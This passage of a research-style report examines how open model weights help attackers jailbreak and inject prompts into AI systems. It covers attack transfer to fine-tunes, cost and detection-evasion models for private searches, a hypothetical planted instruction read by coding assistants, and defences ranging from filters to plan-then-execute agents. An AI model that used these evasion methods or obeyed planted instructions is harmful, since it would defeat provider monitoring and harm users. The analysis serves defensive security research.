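Some of this success would have been possible without knowing the target's base model. The new attack often succeeded on more than 60% of requests even when the attacker built the prompts on a different base model. Prompts built on the target's own base model usually worked best, but those built on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen's own fine-tune.

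The tests also favoured the attacker, because the practice fine-tunes and the target came from the same training recipe with different data. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data had little effect on the attack against one Llama 2 fine-tune, which suggests that the recipe isn't critical. The models are small and old by now. On two Llama models with 70 billion weights each, the attack succeeded on 52% to 64% of requests, but Tan and colleagues fine-tuned those only with adapters, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning would protect a large model better.

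### Why weak points survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues think that fine-tuning leaves the parts of a model's internal state connected with refusal largely unchanged, so a prompt that gets around refusal in the base model tends to also work on the fine-tuned model.

The main evidence is that the classifier could predict which jailbreaks would carry over to a fine-tune it had never seen, using only the base model's internal states. On Llama 2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time or more when it used states from roughly the 15th layer onwards. It worked even when the unseen model was the only one fine-tuned on mathematics.

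The classifier could predict survival without having found its cause, so using it to steer the search is a better test. When Tan and colleagues gave predicted survival more weight in the search, the attack's success rate on one fine-tuned Llama 2 rose from 56% to 66%. That is a real gain, but the attack already had most of its success with the smaller weight.

This fits the results of Chang and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, who found that models built on the same base had more weaknesses in common than models trained separately. A base model and its fine-tunes seem to share even the weaknesses specific to one training run.

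*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports a similar pattern for images. Image jailbreaks built in the ordinary way on an open model, Qwen2-VL, rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions. Those built while simulating the effects of fine-tuning succeeded more than 86.5% of the time, even on versions with extra safety training. Only about half of the replies counted as toxic on a separate measure, so some of the successes were probably mild.

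### An adapter that stopped the suffixes

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. When the researchers added adapters to three open models, suffixes that had worked well on the base models stopped working altogether. The adapters had at most about 0.1% as many weights as the models.

But Du and colleagues trained these adapters specifically to disrupt searches for suffixes, not for customer service or programming. The training makes searches favour certain rare tokens while keeping the replies harmless, so a search tends either to get stuck or to end with an easily recognised suffix containing one of these tokens.

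Both groups tested Yang and colleagues' method, which removes two of GCG's requirements, and they used two of the same base models. Rates on the base models differ because the groups used different requests and judges.

| Base model | Kind of fine-tuning | Success on the base | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary tasks (Tan and colleagues) | 70% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Snare adapter (Du and colleagues) | 38% | 0% |
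| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary tasks (Tan and colleagues) | 57% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Snare adapter (Du and colleagues) | 89% | 0% |

The amount of fine-tuning can't explain the difference, since Snare trained far fewer weights than the ordinary fine-tuning. The purpose of the training seems to matter much more. Du and colleagues also trained adapters of the same size simply to refuse the same harmful requests. They then attacked these models directly with AutoDAN, which improves readable prompts through repeated small changes. The attack's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 8B but went from 61% to 62% on Qwen2.5 7B.

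The zeros should be read with care because Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it works and its prompt contains none of the rare tokens. When they ran the attack by Yang and colleagues directly on the protected models, it drew harmful answers to 30.3% of requests but scored zero because every prompt contained a rare token. The zeros for suffixes brought over from a base model most likely reflect outright failure, because none of the prompts produced by running GCG on the unprotected Qwen model contained a rare token.

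The two studies are therefore compatible. Suffixes found on a base model lose some of their effectiveness on an ordinary fine-tune and nearly all of it on a model trained to resist them. An attack designed with fine-tuning in mind loses much less on ordinary fine-tunes, but neither study tested such an attack on a Snare model. Both studies also gave the attacker one finished prompt per request. No successes in 100 requests would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so an attacker with many different prompts might still succeed.

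### Choosing an attack on the released model

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) measured how well a released model predicts which attacks will work on a fine-tuned version. The study used Laya, a small open model that reads a message and a list of options, such as "complaint", "praise" and "neutral", and gives each option a probability instead of writing text. Software may then act on the answer without anyone checking it.

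The released version of Laya and a fine-tuned version were each tested against 45 attacks meant to make Laya choose an option picked by the attacker. Most of the attacks added a sentence to the message. The fine-tuned version had trained on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained injected instructions. The attacks ranked in almost the same order of success on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the average success rate for the main kinds of injected sentence fell from 55.8% on the released version to 31.2% on the fine-tuned one. An attacker who tested on the released weights would therefore pick good attacks but overestimate how often they would succeed against the fine-tuned version.

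Testing attacks privately on the released weights still helps an attacker a lot in choosing one to use against a fine-tuned version. The strongest attack on the released version, which succeeded 85.6% of the time there, was also the strongest on the fine-tuned version, at 60.6%. A set of 34 attacks that included it averaged 23.2% on the fine-tuned version. An attacker who tried five of the 34 at random on each message, and kept whichever worked, would have succeeded 53.9% of the time, less often than with the single strongest attack.

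Training against injections also made a large difference here. The same kinds of sentence worked only 2.7% of the time on a version trained with 761 extra examples of injected messages. This protection weakens if the attacker can try many strings. An average string worked 5.3% of the time on another version, trained on several kinds of attack, but at least one of the 34 strings worked on 57.9% of messages.

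The correlation of 0.95 may not hold for chat models or agents. Laya has 421 million weights, the messages were synthetic, and Khan and P wrote the attacks by hand. They did not run gradient searches or test any model that generates text.

### One planted text, many readers

Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents read material from strangers and can act on it. A coding assistant may read a public repository, and a browsing assistant may read any web page. An attacker who plants an instruction there can't watch how each assistant responds and adjust the wording, and a clumsy attempt may alert whoever runs the site. But with the model's weights, the attacker can build a mock assistant with similar tools, test versions of the page on it hundreds of times, and publish only the one that works best.

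Suppose 1,000 coding assistants read the same repository, where an attacker has hidden a line telling them to add a limerick to the user's code. The line works 50% of the time on the open model the attacker used to develop it. It works 25% of the time on private fine-tunes of that model, a drop similar to the one Tan and colleagues measured for GCG, and 2% of the time on unrelated models. To get the expected number of limericks, multiply the number of assistants of each kind by the success rate for that kind, then add the results.

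| What the assistants run | If one model dominates | If ten unrelated models share the market equally |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's model, unchanged | 600 × 50% = 300 | 100 × 50% = 50 |
| Private fine-tunes of it | 300 × 25% = 75 | None |
| Unrelated models | 100 × 2% = 2 | 900 × 2% = 18 |
| Expected limericks | 377 | 68 |

The attacker does the same work in both cases but gets more than five times the result when one model dominates. To get about the same result in the divided market, the attacker would need to search on six of the ten models and plant six different lines, assuming the lines work independently.

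*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring this shared risk by the number of distinct attacks needed to compromise a whole pool of models. It also warns that the risk can spread between models with different bases, because developers often fine-tune open models on the outputs of a few leading ones. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments support this, since attacks transferred better after one model was trained on another's answers.

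In the limerick example, each assistant reads the repository once. If they read it every day, more of them would eventually comply, except where a fixed system prompt blocks the line every time.

### How widely companies reuse the same models

Nobody seems to have published a count of commercial products by the model they run, but downloads are heavily concentrated. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models, and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appear each day. Alibaba itself reports more than 300,000 derivatives and more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026).

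The leading model families can change quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Products built earlier may still run the older models.

Downloads are only a rough guide to exposure, since one company may download the same file many times and many derivatives are experiments or compressed copies. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys surveyed running machines instead. According to The Hacker News (2026), they found 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a program for hosting open models, and were reachable from the public internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* ranks the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families first, second and third by every counting method it uses.

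SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* adds that 48% of these machines could use tools, including ones that run code. The researchers consider these more dangerous than machines that only produce text, because a hijacked model could carry out privileged operations. Nearly a fifth of the machines had no identifiable owner, so someone who found a shared weakness could not warn everyone affected.

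Counting machines by model family probably overstates how many a single attack could reach. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and an attack on one size may fail on another. The prompts that Tan and colleagues built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked on 40.2% of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, but 0.6% of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B.

None of these studies and surveys documents a real attack by someone who practised on a private copy of the target's weights. SentinelOne and Censys counted exposed machines, not attacks on them. An attack prepared this way would also be hard to recognise, because the practice leaves no record on the victim's systems and investigators can't tell from the planted text where the attacker tested it.

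## Does publishing weights make attacks cheaper?

Publishing weights makes some attacks cheaper, but attackers save little on computing. They save more because nobody can watch a private search, and because a local copy lets them run search code that other people have already written. No real attacker has published what it spent, so the best guide to these savings is a simple model based on rental prices and research budgets.

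### A simple cost model

An attacker who searches on a private copy pays for skilled work and for computing:

offline cost = W + H × r

where W is the value of the work, H is the number of GPU-hours and r is the rental price per hour. An attacker who searches through a provider's service pays fees instead, and also risks a loss if the provider notices:

online cost = W + n × f + P × L

where n is the number of queries, f is the fee for each, P is the chance that the provider notices in time to act, and L is what the attacker then loses. That could be an account, or months of work if the provider patches the weakness before the attacker has used it. If each query has an independent chance d of giving the attacker away, then

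P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The value of W need not be the same in both cases, because some targets take much more skill to attack than others.

### The price of a private search

A GCG-sized search costs a few dollars. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, listed an Nvidia A100 at $2.19 an hour in November 2026 (*GPU Cloud Pricing*). The original GCG code takes about two hours for a standard run of 256,000 evaluations, so one run costs about $4.38. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports shorter times for GCG on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *Claudini* sets its budgets in arithmetic operations, which convert to A100 hours at the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁴ operations per second.

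| Search | A100 time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| GCG for one request, original code | 2 hours | $4.38 |
| GCG for 100 requests, one at a time (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis) | 18–24 hours | $39–53 |
| GCG for one universal suffix (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis) | 4–6 hours | $9–13 |
| *Claudini*, one attack on a model with 8 billion weights | 17 minutes | $0.61 |
| *Claudini*, one attack on a model with 70 billion weights | 2.8 hours | $6.08 |

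A standard GCG run against a model that used 700 billion weights for each token would cost about $440, which is still cheap for an attack that works on many requests.

Rental prices have more than halved since Zou and colleagues published GCG, although they have stopped falling. The H100, a faster chip than the A100, rented for $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By late November the price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even at the 2023 price, two hours would have cost about $13, so rental prices have probably never stopped a determined attacker.

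Attackers used to be limited more by skill than by money, but published code has reduced the skill they need. Anyone can download GCG, and *Claudini* also released the attack algorithms that its AI agents wrote. The main run to develop them tested about 100 algorithms on five targets each, with a budget of 10¹⁷ operations per search. If every search had used its whole budget, the computing would have cost about $300 at Runpod's price, not counting the agents' fees or the time of the people who supervised them.

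### The price of searching in public

The best public figures for an online search come from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the paper, an automated black-box attack on one provider's filters took about 660,000 queries and $330, and drew many flags on accounts that were exempt from bans.

That is a twentieth of a cent per query. At the same rate, 256,000 queries would cost $128, about 30 times the price of the GCG run on rented hardware. GCG couldn't run this way because it needs gradients, and fees vary with the model and the length of the text. But $128 is little money for a serious attacker, so the fee alone would be little reason to search in private.

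Detection is a much better reason. The table shows P, the chance that the provider notices, for two assumed values of d.

| Queries | If one query in 100,000 gives the attacker away | If one in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 69 | 0.07% | 7% |
| 256,000 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 660,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of queries will almost certainly be noticed, even if the provider misses nearly all of them. AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. An attacker could keep opening new accounts, but these would quickly become the largest expense. If one query in 1,000 led to a ban and each new account cost $20, 660,000 queries would require 660 accounts and cost $13,200 in account fees.

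The $330 fee also excludes skilled labor. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, or about 36 times the fee. Searching privately avoids detection during the search, but it doesn't necessarily avoid this labor cost, because attacking a well-defended product may still require a new method.

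*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues), the paper behind AISI's figures, recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because the search for an attack triggers so many flags. An attack perfected on a private copy of the model would leave far less of a pattern to find.

### Carrying attacks over to a closed model

An attacker who prepares candidates on an open model still has to try them on the closed one. If each has an independent chance p of working, the number needed for an even chance of at least one success is

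n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 69 candidates for p = 1% and two for p = 30%, which give a 51% chance of success. Both values of p fall within the range researchers have measured, from under 2% for GCG injections to 70% for fake conversations, each against GPT-5.

Preparing 69 GCG candidates at $4.38 each costs about $300, nearly the same as AISI spent on queries. The two costs are not directly comparable, because a suffix that overcomes a model's refusals may not get past a separate filter. But the provider would receive only 69 suspicious requests from the GCG attack, compared with many thousands from AISI's.

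Even 69 may be too many if the provider reacts quickly. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a chance d that the provider bans the attacker for good. Each attempt then either works, fails and ends in a ban, or changes nothing. Attempts that change nothing can be ignored, so with an unlimited supply of independent candidates, the chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that each attempt works | 1% chance of a ban per failure | 10% chance | 50% chance |
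|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |

Strict enforcement greatly reduces the chance of success for an attacker with weak candidates, and spending more on computing can't make up for it. But an attacker with strong candidates has a fair chance even against a provider that responds to half of all failed attempts with a ban.

### Why 69 candidates may not be enough

Candidates from the same search tend to succeed or fail together because they usually come from the same surrogate and aim at the same kind of opening, and they all face the same system prompt and filters. If the target lacks the weakness that the search exploited, they all fail.

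Suppose there is one chance in ten that the target has that weakness. If it does, each candidate works 10% of the time, and if it doesn't, none work. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 69 candidates works is about 10%, not 50%. A thousand more candidates of the same kind wouldn't raise it, but candidates from a different surrogate or a different kind of attack might.

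Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found a similar ceiling in *Risk Under Pressure*. They developed GCG suffixes on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion. The share of harmful requests that the larger model answered rose quickly over the first few steps of the search, then levelled off at about 15%. They conclude that this limit depended on the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target, and that more computing would not have raised it.

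Candidates also differ in strength, which can help the attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made on Gemma 2 2B for a single request, that varied widely in how many other requests they worked on. If one of 69 candidates has a 69% chance of working and the rest have none, the average chance is 1%, but trying all of them gives a 69% chance of at least one success. An attacker who could identify the strong candidate beforehand would need only one try for the same chance. Testing on a private copy helps identify it to the extent that strength on the copy predicts strength on the target.

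### Learning from failures

A run of failures doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so rates up to about 3/n are still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 69 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
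| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model resists all 300 attacks in a test, its provider can therefore say only that the attack success rate is probably no more than 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 69 new candidates would still have an even chance that at least one works. Results from 300 variants of a single suffix support even less, since the variants may amount to little more than one independent trial. Failures with one kind of attack also put no upper limit on how often another kind works.

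### How long an attack lasts

An attack's cost per use depends on how many times the attacker can use it before it stops working. Suppose an attack costs $300 to develop and the attacker uses it ten times a day. If the provider patches the weakness after two weeks, the attacker will have used the attack 140 times, at $2.14 per use. If the attack works for a year, each use costs about 8 cents.

Providers of closed models can shorten this period. AISI told the affected companies about its attack before publishing it, and they developed specific countermeasures. Developers can't patch weights they have already published, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives as one reason open-weight models are particularly hard to protect. An attack on such a model keeps working wherever someone runs the same weights in a similar setting.

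Attackers can also share the work of a lasting attack, as with the edited copies of GLM-5.3 that people put online. A jailbreak for a closed model can spread too, but the more people use it, the sooner the provider is likely to notice and patch it.

An update to a closed model may make an attack on it useless, even if the attacker developed the attack on an open surrogate. The attacker still has the surrogate, the code and any untried candidates, and can start again from there.

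### When cheap attacks already work

A private search saves an attacker little if a few ready-made prompts would work. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computing three attacks needed. The first was GCG. In the second, PAIR, a language model rewrites the request after each failure. The third drew at random on eight human-written templates and disguises. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests. The researchers measured the average computing used per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

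| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Trillion operations per request to break half | Requests broken within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 39 | 97% |
| Human-written templates | 23 | 94% |

GCG needed about 17 times as much computing as the templates. The difference in money is trivial, since 400 trillion operations take about four seconds on an A100 and cost a quarter of a cent. These GCG runs used ten steps of 128 candidates, which is far shorter than the standard run. The templates' more important advantage is that an attacker can try ten of them on almost any chat service without having the model's weights, and probably without attracting much attention.

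Gradient search is sometimes efficient. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GCG succeeded on 54% of requests with up to 250 steps against Vicuna-7B, an old model. PAIR succeeded on 17% in up to 20 rounds, hardly more than the 16% for a single persuasive rewording. The two studies used different targets, judges and models to write the prompts, so they don't show which attack is more efficient in general, only that the answer can depend on the set-up.

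Safety training can also change how these attacks compare. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra training against harmful requests in ordinary language. The extra training raised the computing that PAIR needed to break half the requests from 31 to 45 trillion operations, and the computing that the templates needed from 21 to 25 trillion. But the success rate of GCG, a gradient search, rose from 36% to 67%. If developers keep training models to resist readable attacks, gradient search could become more useful by comparison, and it is the only one of the three attacks that requires a model's weights.

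Protection also varies by category of harm. On the extra-trained version, the amount of computing the templates needed varied by a factor of about five across categories and was highest for harassment.

### How long experts need

For the best-defended closed systems, the main expense is expert time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, but more than seven hours on the later one, which also required a new kind of jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the cost rises from about $17 to more than $700. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

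Human testers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the filters in AISI's 2026 test, with only one full success. This total covers many people, so it isn't the time one expert would need, but it suggests that some defences had become much stronger than the seven-hour figure implies.

Most systems are easier to break. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available techniques. Experts needed very little time to jailbreak open-weight models, about as little as for the less well-defended closed systems. Even on a well-defended system, it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how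 much effort companies put into their safeguards.

How much a private copy saves an attacker depends on the target. The ten-minute jailbreak relied on a publicly known weakness, so a copy could have saved at most ten minutes. A surrogate could save more on a target that takes seven hours to break, but only if attacks developed on it also work on the target, and nobody seems to have measured how many expert hours a surrogate saves. The saving is probably largest for a product that runs on published weights and resists ordinary prompts, such as an assistant built on Meta-SecAlign-70B. An attacker can search for exploits directly on that model for about $6 per attack.

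### The same copy for defenders

A company that builds a product on an open model can run GCG or the *Claudini* algorithms on it before launch, for the same few dollars per attack that an attacker would pay, and then change its defences. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand such automated search, and that secrecy about attacks mostly helps people who would find them anyway.

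Outside researchers gain even more, because they don't need permission to experiment on open models. Much of what is publicly known about how suffixes work, why attacks transfer and which defences fail comes from such experiments. To do comparable work on a closed service, AISI needed the provider's cooperation, including accounts that wouldn't be banned. Few independent researchers can get that cooperation, and those without it are as likely to be banned as an attacker.

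A developer can get some of this benefit without publishing the weights, by giving them to selected testers or exempting those testers from bans. But the developer then chooses the testers and can limit what they examine, and far fewer people look for weaknesses.

An attacker needs only one working weakness and can use it immediately. A researcher who finds the same weakness in published weights can warn operators and help the developer improve the next model, but each operator still running the old model has to act separately.

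## What protects a system whose model attackers can copy?

An operator who builds on published weights should expect attackers to have tested their attacks beforehand. Many researchers test a new defence only against a fixed list of older attacks. Those tests give little evidence of how well the defence would work against such attackers, because the people who wrote the older attacks had never seen it.

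### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 defences against attackers who could adjust to them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but in these tests the rates rose above 90% for most of the 12.

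Three of the 12 defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from a stranger. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are safeguard models used as filters. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, run a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

All the attacks repeat one loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising and uses them to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning (which trains a model to write attacks by rewarding its successes), with a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, and with more than 500 people who entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

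The table shows results for the rewriting method on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated office used in earlier tests. An attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts made the assistant carry out the attacker's task. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
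|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

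GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini, but most of the defences made little difference for it. Successful searches were usually short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defence.

Human contestants did even better than the automated search. Together they succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best single contestant succeeded on 75%.

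Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, an optimised safety prompt called RPO. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. They consider gradients unreliable for text because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Against image classifiers, however, gradient algorithms that needed little computation beat defences more reliably than any person could. For now, an attacker who holds a language model's weights probably gains more from unlimited private attempts than from the gradients.

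A defence that an attacker can eventually break may still make each attempt less likely to work. In one contest scenario, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its reasoning mode, from 11.1% to 0.4%. The lower success rate is a real obstacle if every attempt goes to a live product, where somebody may notice, but a small one if attackers can run MELON and an open model on their own computers and send only the attempt that worked.

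### Training the model to resist

Training on known attacks has protected models mainly against those attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios, and half of those successes took 37 queries or fewer. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.

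Researchers faced the same problem with image classifiers a decade ago. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that generated new attacks throughout the run gave those classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack it generated. KataGo's nine rounds of training against new adversaries had a similar outcome.

Operators can also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. This roughly halves the success of ordinary suffixes found on the public base model, but is much less effective against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning. Snare, the adapter that steers searches towards rare "trap" tokens, is the most promising version so far. Du and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them. When the attacker knew a fifth of the list, 28% of the attack prompts still contained a trap token. That fell to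 1% when the attacker knew the whole list, so the operator could no longer recognise attacks that way. But the attacks still failed on every request, even when GCG ran for 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500.

That is encouraging, though the test used only GCG and one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The natural next test is Yang and colleagues' method with the trap tokens ruled out, since it got harmful answers from Snare models when it could use those tokens. Snare takes little compute to run, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

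Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its filters, so a developer who wants to protect the published file has to build the protection in through training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes. Kuo and colleagues propose ART, an addition to existing defences that reduced the success of prefilling and abliteration attacks by 10% to 20%. Those attacks had success rates of up to 96% on protected models, so many could still succeed with ART in place.

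Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, because a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and sharply reduced knowledge of biological threats, although it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

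### Random changes to the input

A defence called SmoothLLM relies on adversarial suffixes being fragile. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs them all and goes with the majority of the responses. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 60-character suffix has about a 0.2% chance (0.9⁶⁰) of surviving intact. But a request in ordinary English still makes sense with a few typos.

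The results follow that pattern. They are averages over the three open models Du and colleagues tested, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 35% | 4% |
| Handwritten template with random search | 85% | 51% |
| AutoDAN (readable prompt) | 46% | 38% |

SmoothLLM also added 39 seconds on average, which most chat products couldn't tolerate.

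Random changes to a prompt have one advantage against an attacker with a copy of the model, because the operator can publish the whole method without revealing which characters will change next time. The random draw works a little like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker can still use the copy to test which prompts work despite most random changes, and readable prompts already do.

### Filters and monitoring on the server

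An attacker can't switch off a filter that runs on someone else's server. If the filter's weights are also secret, the attacker has to probe the live product to learn what it blocks. Against standard attacks, the best safeguard models that Du and colleagues tried cut the average success rate from 53% to 1% or less, but they took roughly 2 to 12 seconds per request. Filters did worse against adaptive attacks, and two of those tested also cut the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

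Google keeps Model Armor's weights private, while anyone can download PromptGuard's. When each filter guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Model Armor and 94% against PromptGuard. Because these are different filters, the gap isn't an exact measure of the value of secrecy. Hidden weights didn't make Model Armor robust, but they did require the attacker to send queries to Google.

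Davies and colleagues recommended monitoring across many queries, which builds on this but covers only the queries that reach the server. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 attempts to overcome a model's refusals and another 50 to pass a secret filter. The provider of a closed model could see all 10,050 attempts, but if the weights are public, the attacker can make the first 10,000 on their own hardware and the provider could see only the last 50.

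Providers can also stop returning token probabilities. This would block the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran against GPT-4 Turbo, because that search relied on the probabilities. It would do little against the search by Nasr and colleagues, who found probabilities unhelpful as a guide and had a second model score the replies from 1 to 10 instead. Customers who use probabilities to judge how confident a model is would lose them. Hiding probabilities is pointless for a product built on published weights, since attackers can compute them on their own copy.

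### Limits on what an agent may do

Some defences don't depend on the model behaving well. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the assistant decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted content. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the plan is to fetch the page and summarise it. An instruction on the page to send an email has no effect, because sending email isn't in the plan.

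Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email says, the assistant's plan has to depend on that email, so a fake email from the boss is a threat again.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a related design, in which software outside the model decides which actions to authorise. The attacker, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights, had ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios. Even with full inside knowledge of the system, it never got an action authorised or changed which action the user had approved. The system's other defences, which work on the text going through the model, stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks. The paper argues that developers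 can measure and improve these text-based defences but can never guarantee them.

An exact copy of the model gives attackers little help against limits enforced by separate software, because that software blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. Such limits are the best protection available for an agent built on published weights, but they can't prevent harm from the text itself, such as dangerous instructions or a misleading summary.

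### Closed models with open relatives

A company that sells closed models and also publishes open ones may be giving attackers a good surrogate for the closed ones. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer and training techniques similar to those for o3, a closed reasoning model. OpenAI describes their personality as similar to the models in ChatGPT. Since attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways, a cautious company might build its open models differently from its closed ones.

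So far there is little sign that attacks transfer better between models from the same developer. Fake conversations developed on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked no better on OpenAI's GPT-5 than on a Google model, and in the web-agent tests by Korgul and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was a better guide to GPT-5 than gpt-oss-120b was. A developer that built its open and closed models separately would also have to do much of the work twice, and an attacker could still make a surrogate more like the closed model by training it on that model's answers.

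### Which defences survive publication

| What the defence relies on | Example | What happens when attackers know the design |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden test | MELON | Adaptive attacks on Llama 3.3 70B rise from 76% to 95% |
| A secret list of tokens | Snare's tracing | Almost no attack prompts contain the tokens; resistance to GCG remains |
| Fresh random choices | SmoothLLM | Gibberish suffixes should still fail; readable prompts already work |
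| Weights kept on a server | Hosted filters, private fine-tunes | Attackers still have to query the product or use a surrogate |
| Rules outside the model | CaMeL, authorisation software | No change, within the tasks the rules allow |

Knowing MELON's design helped, but the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge. The contestants beat every challenge without being told whether a defence was in place. These results are the main evidence for the view that a defence relying on secrecy is fragile. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and make their defences easy for others to attack, so that somebody finds the flaws early.

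Publishing a model's weights is a bigger step than publishing a defence. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise the choices a developer made in training, and that without strong open models a few companies would hold most of the expertise. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1's release let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model.

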